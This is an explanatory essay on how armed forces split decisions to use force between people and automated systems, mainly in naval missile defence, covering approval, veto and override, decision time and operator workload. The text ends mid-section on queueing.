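# Shared human and machine control over the use of force, and how it holds up when time is short

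## What does it mean for people and machines to share a decision to use force?

Armed forces share a decision to use force between people and machines when an automated system does part of the work of choosing, approving or stopping an attack and a person does the rest. The term coercive decision covers everything from a single shot to a nuclear launch, including threats. The practice is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. In 1980, the U.S. Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down a missile by itself, on a ship. International rules have come more slowly. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding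 treaty.

### One missile, stage by stage

On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen, fired a cruise missile into the Red Sea that came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The attack caused no injuries or damage. Four officials told CNN that destroyers had until then stopped such missiles at eight miles or more (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which means a missile covers eight miles in about 42 seconds and one mile in about five. An official declined to tell Navy Times why the ship had used the gun when it carried longer-range missiles (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

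An engagement is one act of attacking one target, from selecting it to the effect of the weapon. In ship defence, this means detecting, identifying, deciding, firing and assessing, and the Phalanx gun can do all of these. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it detects and evaluates a threat, tracks it, engages it and assesses the kill. At its maximum rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds, so stopping matters too. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* includes cease fire among the automated functions. Before an engagement, people switch the gun on and set the criteria for what it may shoot. The newer version also has control stations. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, operators can use them to track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages.

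People do more of the work when an object is farther from the ship. They sit in the combat information center, a dim room full of screens where 10 to 20 sailors keep watch under a tactical action officer. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes how people and machines identify an object together. Radar and software detect it and show it as a track, a numbered symbol on the screen. The officer locks onto the track and judges what it is likely to be from its height, speed and heading, while other ship systems help confirm or correct the guess.

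On the U.S. Navy destroyers that faced Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, a person decided whether to fire. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the text of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason says his crew can see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out, and he then has 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. At the 3,000 miles an hour his admiral quoted, a missile travels between seven and thirteen miles in that time. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) lists the questions that destroyer's commander said his crew had to answer: whether the missile is inbound, whether the ship's weapons can reach it, and whether any sailor is on the open deck. If the answers allow it, the crew fires an interceptor and watches the screens for the hit.

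Nobody ashore is involved during those seconds. The captain acts under pre-delegation, meaning that his superiors have authorized him in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. Pre-delegation replaces consultation, which is the duty to ask a superior, a lawyer, an ally or a legislature before deciding, whether or not their answer is binding.

### Command, control and the software in between

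Soldiers use "command and control" as a single phrase, but the distinction between the two matters once a machine does some of the work. Command means setting aims and limits, while control means directing a particular act. The admiral who ordered the fleet into the Red Sea exercised command, and a captain who chooses to fire at one missile exercises control. With the Phalanx, the captain can keep command and leave control to the gun. He decides that it may fire and at what kind of object, and the gun selects the object and the moment. He is still responsible for the shot, but he made his decision earlier, when he knew less about the target the gun would hit.

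Diplomats dispute whether that earlier decision is enough. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report that requires control and human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons. Soon afterwards, Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of such weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control. Both governments could accept the same words because "control" can mean steering each attack or setting limits beforehand. Campaigners and many states ask for meaningful human control, by which they mean that people must have enough information, time and power to determine each use of force.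 The United States directive on autonomy in weapons instead calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, which may vary with the weapon and its use.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Phalanx fits this definition when its crew leaves it to run, even if a sailor stands by to stop it. In September 2026, 128 countries, by the count in AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), agreed on a text that defines such weapons in much the same way, by whether the system can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is, so it covers a simple gun from 1980 but not a far more capable program that only recommends targets.

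Such a program is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. The software that labels tracks in the combat information center is used this way whenever an officer gives the order to fire. An officer with ten seconds and a screen that shows a hostile missile will nearly always fire, and usually should, but the software's output has then largely determined the decision before the officer makes it. The practical difference between advice and attack can therefore be small even when the legal line between them is clear.

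### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the person's role in an attack, and its labels are still used. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person vetoes the attack before it starts or overrides the system by taking control or stopping it after the attack has begun. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Approval and veto differ in the default, which is what the system does when no person responds.

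The scheme is useful as a first sorting, but it describes a person's formal position and omits most of what makes that position worth having, including what the person knows. Officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz described several ways the picture can go wrong. Long streaks of false echo can look like an object heading for the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. When a drone and a friendly jet fly similar courses, the radar or the watch team can swap their tracks, so that one carries the other's label. Ships in a group share labels over a data network, and one participant can force a label onto a track even when another disagrees. An officer who relies on such a label to approve a shot is in the loop by any definition, but may be wrong about what he is shooting at. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 jet during a sustained drone and missile attack.

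The scheme also leaves out how much time a supervisor has to act. It counts a supervisor as on the loop whether they have 40 seconds to stop a gun or only five. This decision window runs from the first usable warning to the last moment when a decision can still change the outcome. Tempo, the rate at which decisions arrive, matters too, because one crew has to divide its attention among them. Nieberg reported that the Carney met 19 threats on a single day in October 2023. On 26 December, the destroyer USS Laboon, with help from carrier jets, shot down 17 missiles and drones in ten hours.

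The designer must also choose a default, which is what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. Holding fire is probably the cautious default on a city street, but neither default is safe in general, so the designer is choosing which mistake a missed response will lead to. Suppose a ship is under attack and the officer is busy with another track. If the system waits for approval, it won't stop an incoming missile. If it fires unless the officer vetoes, it will fire at the missile, but it will also fire at a friendly aircraft it has mistaken for one, killing the pilot.

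### Why share the decision at all

The machine's first advantage is speed, and in the last mile little outweighs it. Machines also don't tire. A radar and a computer work as well at four in the morning as at noon, while a crew in the Red Sea has to stay alert from the day it enters the area until the day it leaves. Machines also help when there is a lot to track. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that checking and rechecking identities is hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen aircraft and a mixture of missiles and drones. But the same officer said that it does not take much for a warship's radar or other systems to crash.

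People bring context, meaning knowledge of the situation that the sensor doesn't measure. How much context an attack needs depends on the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons carry a significantly lower risk of hitting something civilian when they attack objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, since a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender. This is a strong reason to treat the defence of a ship as the easy case, because an incoming missile cannot surrender and there are often few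 bystanders near it at sea. Even there, airliners and friendly jets may be in the sky, and an officer told Ziezulewicz that drones behave so much like aircraft that it is hard to tell them apart.

Another reason is legal, since a court can try a commander but not a gun. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed language in the United Nations draft that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. If they cannot, someone must have enough control over the decision to be held accountable for it fairly. A sailor who had five seconds to act and a misleading label to go on is a poor candidate, and the officer who chose the settings may be a better one.

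People can also refuse to attack a target that satisfies every written rule, because the situation has changed since the rules were written or because the attack would be wrong, whereas a machine fires whenever its firing conditions are met. Refusing is dangerous when the threat is real, so armed forces limit it. Those who want a human in every engagement value the ability to refuse above all else, since it is the only safeguard that does not depend on someone having foreseen the problem.

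### When a veto is a power

Most compromises between speed and human judgment give a person a veto, so the machine proceeds unless the person stops it. The veto gives that person power over the decision only if they can use it in time and have better information than the machine.

A supervisor's veto prevents a wrong attack only if she recognises the error and can respond in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is about to attack the wrong target in 20 engagements. If its supervisor can respond in time in half of them, and recognises the error in half of those, she prevents five wrong attacks and 15 go ahead. If a faster stop button let her respond in time in every engagement, ten would still go ahead, because she would still recognise the error only half the time.

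Better information is the harder condition to meet. A supervisor who sees only the machine's display and labels has no independent basis for disagreeing with it. If she vetoes on instinct, she will cancel correct shots as well as mistaken ones, and in ship defence cancelling a correct shot lets a missile through. She is more likely to go along with the display. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite other available evidence. The former destroyer captain described the second kind of error to Ziezulewicz, explaining how a crew can dismiss false echoes so routinely that one day it dismisses a real missile.

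As an example of better information, he described an unknown track at 10,000 feet, moving at 340 knots towards the aircraft carrier. His first thought would be that it was an F/A-18, and other systems would soon confirm it. He would think so because he knows where the carrier is and what its jets usually do, and that knowledge could prevent a mistaken shot. But a drone can appear at the same bearing and range, a little lower, so he trains his people to lock on, look, verify and interrogate the track again. Each repetition uses up some of the time in which their decision can still affect the outcome.

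## How can authority be divided between approval, veto and override?

Engineers usually describe divided authority with a scale that began in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate unmanned vehicles and mechanical arms under water. The scale has ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole task to a computer that ignores the person. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The table below lists the levels of that version and adds a last column showing what happens when the person stays silent.

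| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
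| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The computer has already acted |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | The computer has already acted |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 replaces approval with veto, so the machine acts by default unless the operator stops it. She may hardly notice the change, because the screen can show the same target and recommendation at both levels. If she answers in time, the result can be the same too. Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, considers the human to have final authority at level 5 but not at level 6.

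Moving from approval to a veto also means that the system's speed, rather than the operator's, limits the rate of fire. Suppose a system proposes 15 targets a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to review each. With approval, she can pass at most six a minute, so at least nine proposals lapse and those targets are missed. With a veto, all 15 attacks can go ahead, at least nine of them without review.

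Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant at automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 finished the procedure fastest on average, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. This is probably because an operator with a veto must still judge each proposal before the deadline, whereas at level 7 the operator has nothing to do until the computer has acted. The operators in this study were software models, so it provides little evidence of how tired or frightened people would behave.

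The scale has no level for override. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the machine acts. Someone who hears at once that a missile has left the ship may still be able to stop it, if its flight is long enough and the ship has a means of stopping it. At level 8 the person has to ask what the machine did, so someone who doesn't think to ask has no chance to stop the missile.

### Grading each part of the work

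A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The single scale would put a destroyer whose captain approves every shot at level 5, although its radar and software gather most of the information and do much of the analysis.

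Automated information gathering can take decisions away from people without anyone noticing. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's fire bell. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors detect it, but the bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or until 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the pilot must commit to taking off. The delay is meant to keep the alarm from provoking a worse mistake. But if a weapon system used a similar filter, a supervisor who could veto every engagement on her screen would have no say over anything the filter left out.

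A committee of the U.S. National Research Council, working on air traffic control, recommended heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information while leaving most decisions to human controllers. This division seems natural for weapons too, but it assumes that the person deciding can still question the analysis. Splitting a single function between a person and a computer can also hurt performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people and a computer generating options together did significantly worse than either did alone. When the computer chose among the options, workload fell and situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on, improved, but performance rose only slightly.

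Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people use automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level describes a formal arrangement, as do the in-, on- and out-of-the-loop labels, and only tests with people can show whether the operator will catch a mistake.

### Who starts an engagement, and what can stop it

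Inagaki lists three modes for the Aegis system, which links the radar, computers and missiles of American destroyers and cruisers. In manual mode, an operator controls everything. In "automatic special", the system prepares the weapon but an operator must press the fire button. In fully automated mode, which is for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to act, the ship defends itself. If the operator does nothing, the ship holds fire in the first two modes and shoots in the third. Accounts disagree about the names. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, uses "auto-special" for a ship that fires by itself.

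People still start the engagement in the automated mode, but they do so earlier, by entering doctrine statements. These set what the computer does automatically when a target meets certain conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the older air defence systems as fixed if-then programs whose behaviour engineers can trace afterwards. A crew can therefore know in principle what it has authorized, but not which aircraft will meet the conditions.

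To override Aegis before launch, the crew needs a display that shows what the system is about to attack and a control that takes it out of automatic mode. Work (2021), a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that both Aegis and Patriot, the U.S. Army's air defence system, can revert quickly to human control, and that this matters most when friendly aircraft share the airspace. After launch, the crew needs some way to stop the missile itself. The Standard Missile 2, for example, relies on a radar beam from the ship in the last phase of its flight, so cutting the beam would deprive it of guidance. The crew would have seconds to realise its mistake and cut the beam.

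Some other American warships carry the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines tracks from several sensors. According to the navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the incoming missile's radar or launches decoys.

Once the crew of a Phalanx gun has switched it to automatic, it fires by default. A sailor who wants to override the gun needs a working control station, a view of the target and a stop command that takes effect in time. At 75 rounds a second, the gun fires 150 more rounds if the sailor hesitates for two seconds.

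The SGR-A1, a sentry gun built for South Korea's side of the Korean demilitarized zone, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to learn whether a weapon fires or holds fire by default. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it, with prototypes in 2006. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and asks for an access code by voice. If the person doesn't give the right code within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a more lethal weapon. According to a 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University, either a soldier or the gun itself could decide to fire. That would mean the gun can start an engagement and fire unless somebody stops it. Samsung Techwin's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically. If he was right, the gun holds fire until a soldier starts the engagement. To intervene remotely, an operator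 needs the gun's cameras, its microphone and a link to it.

The sentry gun also has to classify people who don't give the code, such as a wounded soldier, a deaf one or a lost farmer. An operator watching the camera may see why they haven't answered, if the gun is designed to wait for him.

The question of override is most pressing for munitions that search for their own targets, because they leave the people who launched them behind. Work describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American weapon developed after the Gulf War of 1991 to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. Once a person had started the search, the weapon would have started each attack itself, striking by default. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that it would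 hit the wrong thing, especially on long searches over wide areas. A data link would have let an operator answer the weapon's queries or call it off, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

Other munitions do carry such a link. The American Switchblade, a small drone with a warhead, sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack during the drone's final approach. To do this, the operator needs the video, a working radio link, and enough height and time for the drone to turn away. The operator also needs to know the last point at which an abort will still work. Research suggests that designers can build points for human observation and guidance into a sequence of automated actions where this is feasible and useful.

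An override also needs a default for when jamming cuts the link. If a munition aborts when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it continues, the operator can no longer stop it. Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, and rely on what they have programmed beforehand. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

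### Choosing the default

A small calculation shows what the choice between firing and holding depends on when no human answers. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed engagement is wrong, *c* the harm of carrying out a wrong one and *m* the harm of missing a right one. Firing has an expected cost of *p* × *c*. Holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *m*. Firing is the better default when

*p* × *c* < (1 − *p*) × *m*, which is the same as *p* < *m* / (*m* + *c*).

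As an illustration, let *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 1. If a wrong attack does ten times the harm of a missed one (*c* = 10), the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. The chance of error is below this, so the system should fire. If a wrong attack does 50 times the harm, the threshold drops to 1/51, or 0.020, and the system should hold. The default switches from firing to holding at *c* = 19. A machine with a fixed error rate can therefore need a different default over open sea than under an airliner's route.

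The calculation assumes that both harms can be measured on one scale, that a correct shot always works, and that correct shots and correctly withheld ones do no harm. Relaxing one of these assumptions can reverse the result. If a correct shot stops the threat only half the time, firing prevents only half of *m*, and the threshold for *c* = 10 falls from 0.091 to 0.048. That is just below the error rate of 0.05, so holding becomes the better default.

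The value of *m* can also change for the same target. A ship that holds its fire at eight miles usually has other chances to shoot, so the harm of waiting is modest, but at one mile it may have no other chance. This favours a system that waits for approval at long range and fires by default at close range. The harm *c* varies with the action, too. Launching a decoy by mistake only wastes the decoy, so a system can launch decoys automatically even when its warnings are often false. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a rule that fits this reasoning, which would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack but exempt defences against incoming shells, rockets and missiles.

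The value of *p* is harder to obtain than the formula suggests, because it must be the error rate among engagements that nobody answered, and those are unusual. Operators may fall silent because a real raid has swamped them, in which case most targets are probably genuine, or because the picture makes no sense, in which case more of them are probably false. An error rate measured in calm trials doesn't show which of these is happening.

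Errors may also occur together. If a system makes 20 engagements with *p* = 0.05, it makes one wrong attack on average. Independent errors would usually produce none, one or two wrong attacks, but a single shared cause, such as a bad setting that affects every target, would create a 5 percent chance that all 20 are wrong. The formula gives the same result for both cases because their averages are equal, but a commander should treat them differently. An enemy who learns the default can also exploit it by jamming the operator's link or sending out objects that look like missiles.

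The formula doesn't account for law. The law may forbid an attack that looks acceptable under the formula, and a large value of *m* doesn't make that attack lawful. The calculation is useful only for choosing among lawful defaults.

### Authority that shifts with workload

Early designers tended to assign each function permanently to a person or a machine, whichever they judged better at it. According to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951, people were better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and repetition. Inagaki objects that a person who is better than a machine at a task when fresh may be worse at it after hours on watch. He prefers adaptive automation, in which control moves between person and machine as conditions change.

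Inagaki's main example is an alarm that signals engine failure while an airliner is accelerating for takeoff. If the aircraft is below a critical speed, the pilot should brake; if it is above, the pilot should take off and return to land. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, judge whether it is correct and act. Inagaki compared the expected losses from false alarms, mistaken judgements and late decisions, and showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold the decision throughout. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide when it is very close to that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

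The model also showed that a pilot could keep the decision throughout only if the display read "Go" or "Abort", so that he did not have to work out what "Engine failure" meant at that speed. Inagaki, Takae and Moray then tested the idea in experiments and found that better displays alone did not raise people's accuracy to the level achieved by shifting authority. A ship under missile attack has the same shortage of time, but the comparison is limited because no enemy on a runway is trying to trigger the wrong decision, and stopping an airliner does less harm than shooting one down.

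Control can shift on three kinds of trigger. The simplest is an event the designer defined beforehand, and Inagaki places the Aegis modes in this group. The second is a measurement of the operator, such as heart rate or pupil width, and work moves to the machine when it shows that the load is too high. This can adapt to individuals, but the measurement may come after the operator has fallen behind, and not everyone will accept such monitoring at work. The third is a prediction of overload from a model of the operator, which helps only if the model fits the person on watch.

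When operators decide when to hand over to the automation, those who most need help have the least attention to spare for asking, as the engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch the automation on, but Harris and colleagues found that this choice helped less than automatic switching when workload rose suddenly or unexpectedly. In another study by Harris and colleagues, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Sudden attacks and long watches are both common in air defence, so these results favour some automatic handover there, although they come from laboratory tasks without real danger.

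Scallen, Hancock and Duley moved a tracking task between people and automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. People may also lose track of who is in control, or fail to take control when they mean to. Near Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus pilot accidentally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing. He knew this but did not cancel the mode correctly, and pushed on the controls to keep descending. The autopilot corrected for his push as if it were a disturbance, pulling harder the other way. He responded with more force, and the aircraft crashed. An override has to disconnect the automation from what it controls and show the operator that it has done so.

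### When a machine can block a person

Some aircraft can already override the pilot for a few seconds. An automatic ground collision system on a combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up. If he reacts strongly enough, the computer doesn't intervene, but if he does nothing, it takes control and pulls up for him. Inagaki classes this as level 6 automation. Few pilots would object in principle, because they don't want to hit the ground. A weapon that can block a shot is more contentious, because its operator may want to take that shot.

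Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed such a refusal in the late 2000s under the name "ethical governor". The governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that chooses an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that violates one. An attack that passes must also have a positive order or obligation behind it, and the software looks for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to bystanders. Arkin designed the governor to restrain a robot, but the same check could run after a soldier pulls the trigger and before the gun fires.

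Arkin argued that a robot can wait because it doesn't have to protect its own life, and that fear and anger don't distort its judgement. One of his test cases came from Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed what appeared to be Taliban fighters lined up in a cemetery. The American forces held their fire because their rules forbade an attack there. A governor could enforce such a rule reliably, since the cemetery's location is marked on a map.

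Recognising the men as fighters is much harder, and critics concentrate on it. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has argued that robots lack the means to tell civilians from combatants. If a faulty sensor labels a civilian as a combatant, a governor that applies its rules perfectly can still permit an attack on that civilian. Proportionality, the rule that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, is also hard to turn into a software test. The armed force that uses the governor also writes its constraints, so the governor can only be as strict as that force wants.

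These objections are stronger against using a governor to justify removing the human than against adding one to a human decision. Suppose an operator and a governor each stop 80 percent of wrong attacks and mistakenly stop 10 percent of right ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve an attack lets through 4 percent of wrong attacks, compared with 20 percent for the operator alone. But it also blocks 19 percent of right ones, compared with 10 percent for the operator alone. The gain shrinks if both rely on the same radar track, because a wrong label on that track will probably mislead both.

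Arkin's design lets an operator overrule the governor's refusal to fire if he accepts responsibility. This override protects a crew when the governor mistakes a missile for an airliner. It also lets an operator carry out an unlawful attack if he is determined to, though he can no longer claim that he had no warning. Removing the override would stop him, but it would also leave the crew unable to fire at the misidentified missile.

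## How much time does a human need to intervene, and how much is there?

A person can use a veto or an override only if she needs no more time than she has. The time she has is the decision window. In a missile attack, this is the time until the missile arrives, less the time the interceptor needs to reach it and any delay in passing data and orders between the sensor, the person and the weapon. The time she needs has four parts: noticing that something requires attention, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. She can intervene if

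notice + understand + decide + act ≤ time to arrival − interceptor flight − communication delay.

### How long people take

Research on weapon operators is scarce, so ARI based its case for a five-second minimum partly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game, until a sound, light or vibration signals the driver to take over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite one study in which drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds on average and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds.

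*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after the warning or the dangerous event. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer. In the few experiments that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. A missile flying at 850 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in 1.41 seconds, so it matters whether a weapon's console has an audible alarm. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that trained crews would respond faster than these averages.

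But a driver can act before she understands the situation. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a motorway lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan and marked which were faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds, even though they had only four or six cars to remember. A radar console shows speed and heading as numbers, which should save an officer some of this time, but she also has to identify the object and judge the intent behind it, which has no direct equivalent in the driving task.

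By these figures, a typical driver is already braking or steering several seconds before she could draw an accurate plan of the cars around her. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations might cause both the fast takeovers and the crashes, so this doesn't prove that taking over quickly is harmful. It is also unclear how urgency affects response time, because drivers in this review responded more slowly to urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster.

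Deciding is the hardest part to time separately. In a pilot study for Lu's experiment, seven people pressed the space bar when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was three seconds, though people who felt ready could have been wrong. More complicated decisions take much longer. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), people supervising simulated attack drones took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution.

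Averages also hide slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control with no emergency ahead, sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. A veto period as long as the median response would be too short half the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions that slow people down make their response times more variable, so designers need the widest margin when people are slowest.

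### An example with one missile and then eight

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away. At 850 metres a second it will arrive in about 35 seconds, and at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of the Houthi cruise missiles in the Red Sea, in 100 seconds. If the interceptor needs 10 seconds, the officer has about 25 seconds to review the fast missile or 90 to review the slow one. At 10 seconds per review, she can complete two reviews of the fast missile or nine of the slow one. Ten seconds is within the range of times Lu's participants took to learn the layout of the traffic, but they needed longer to judge speeds.

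She therefore has time to review a single missile twice, even the fast one. Suppose eight arrive together. If they are slow, she can review each once in 80 seconds, with 10 to spare. If her reviews take 12 seconds instead of 10, she finishes only seven in time. If the missiles are fast, she reviews two, and the default applies to the other six. Four officers could review all eight, two each, if every officer knew immediately which two were hers. Adding officers allows more reviews, but it doesn't lengthen the 25 seconds available for each fast missile.

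The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If the eight fast missiles appear 10 seconds apart, one officer can review them all, because she finishes each as the next appears. If they appear 5 seconds apart and she takes them strictly in order, she reviews the first four in time but is too late for the last four. If she instead skips any missile she can no longer review in time, she manages six. An enemy who knows how long a review takes can choose a spacing that overloads her.

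### How many systems one person can supervise

Robot designers have a formula for the number of machines one person can run at once, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. Olsen and Goodrich use the broader term "interaction effort" for this, because most of the work is mental and hard to time. The formula is

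fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

A robot that can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention has a fan-out of six. While the operator attends to one robot, the other five can carry on.

This assumes that the robots need help one after another and that the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to allow for the cases in which neither is true:

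fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot waits 15 seconds on average before the operator attends to it, fan-out drops from six to three. Robots wait either because they are in a queue behind others or because the operator has not realised that anything is wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers, four simulated drones each with orders to destroy air defences. They compared four levels of automation, and at the highest, the computer armed and fired each weapon unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits in the queue for the operator's attention averaged 35 seconds. Waits because the operator hadn't noticed a problem, such as forgetting to fire and leaving a drone circling, averaged 264 seconds. Accounting for these waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36 to 67 percent. The smallest reduction was at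 the highest level of automation, so automatic firing reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The worst results came from the version in which the computer recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods. In the harder sessions, people became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the percentages are rough. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the larger share of waiting is more useful to a designer than the exact figures, because a faster approval button would shorten the queue but wouldn't help people notice problems.

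Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working to an acceptable standard, so when the machines are weapons, it is a poor guide to how many targets she can check. A weapon that flies and fires smoothly without help has a long neglect time, which makes it look easy to supervise in large numbers. If it attacks the wrong vehicle during that time, the operator may have had no reason to look. For a veto, the relevant interval is how long the weapon can go before it proposes an attack, which gets shorter when targets are plentiful.

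### Why queues form before a person is fully busy

An officer who needs 10 seconds to review each target can handle six a minute, but she can fall behind even when they average five, because they don't arrive evenly and she can't use idle time to review targets that haven't appeared yet. If two appear in one minute and ten in the next, she has nothing to review for 40 seconds of the first minute, then has 100 seconds of work to do in 60.

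Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. If targets arrive at random, each review takes the same time *S* and the officer is busy a fraction *u* of the time, then

average wait = *u* × *S* / (2 × (1 − *u*)).

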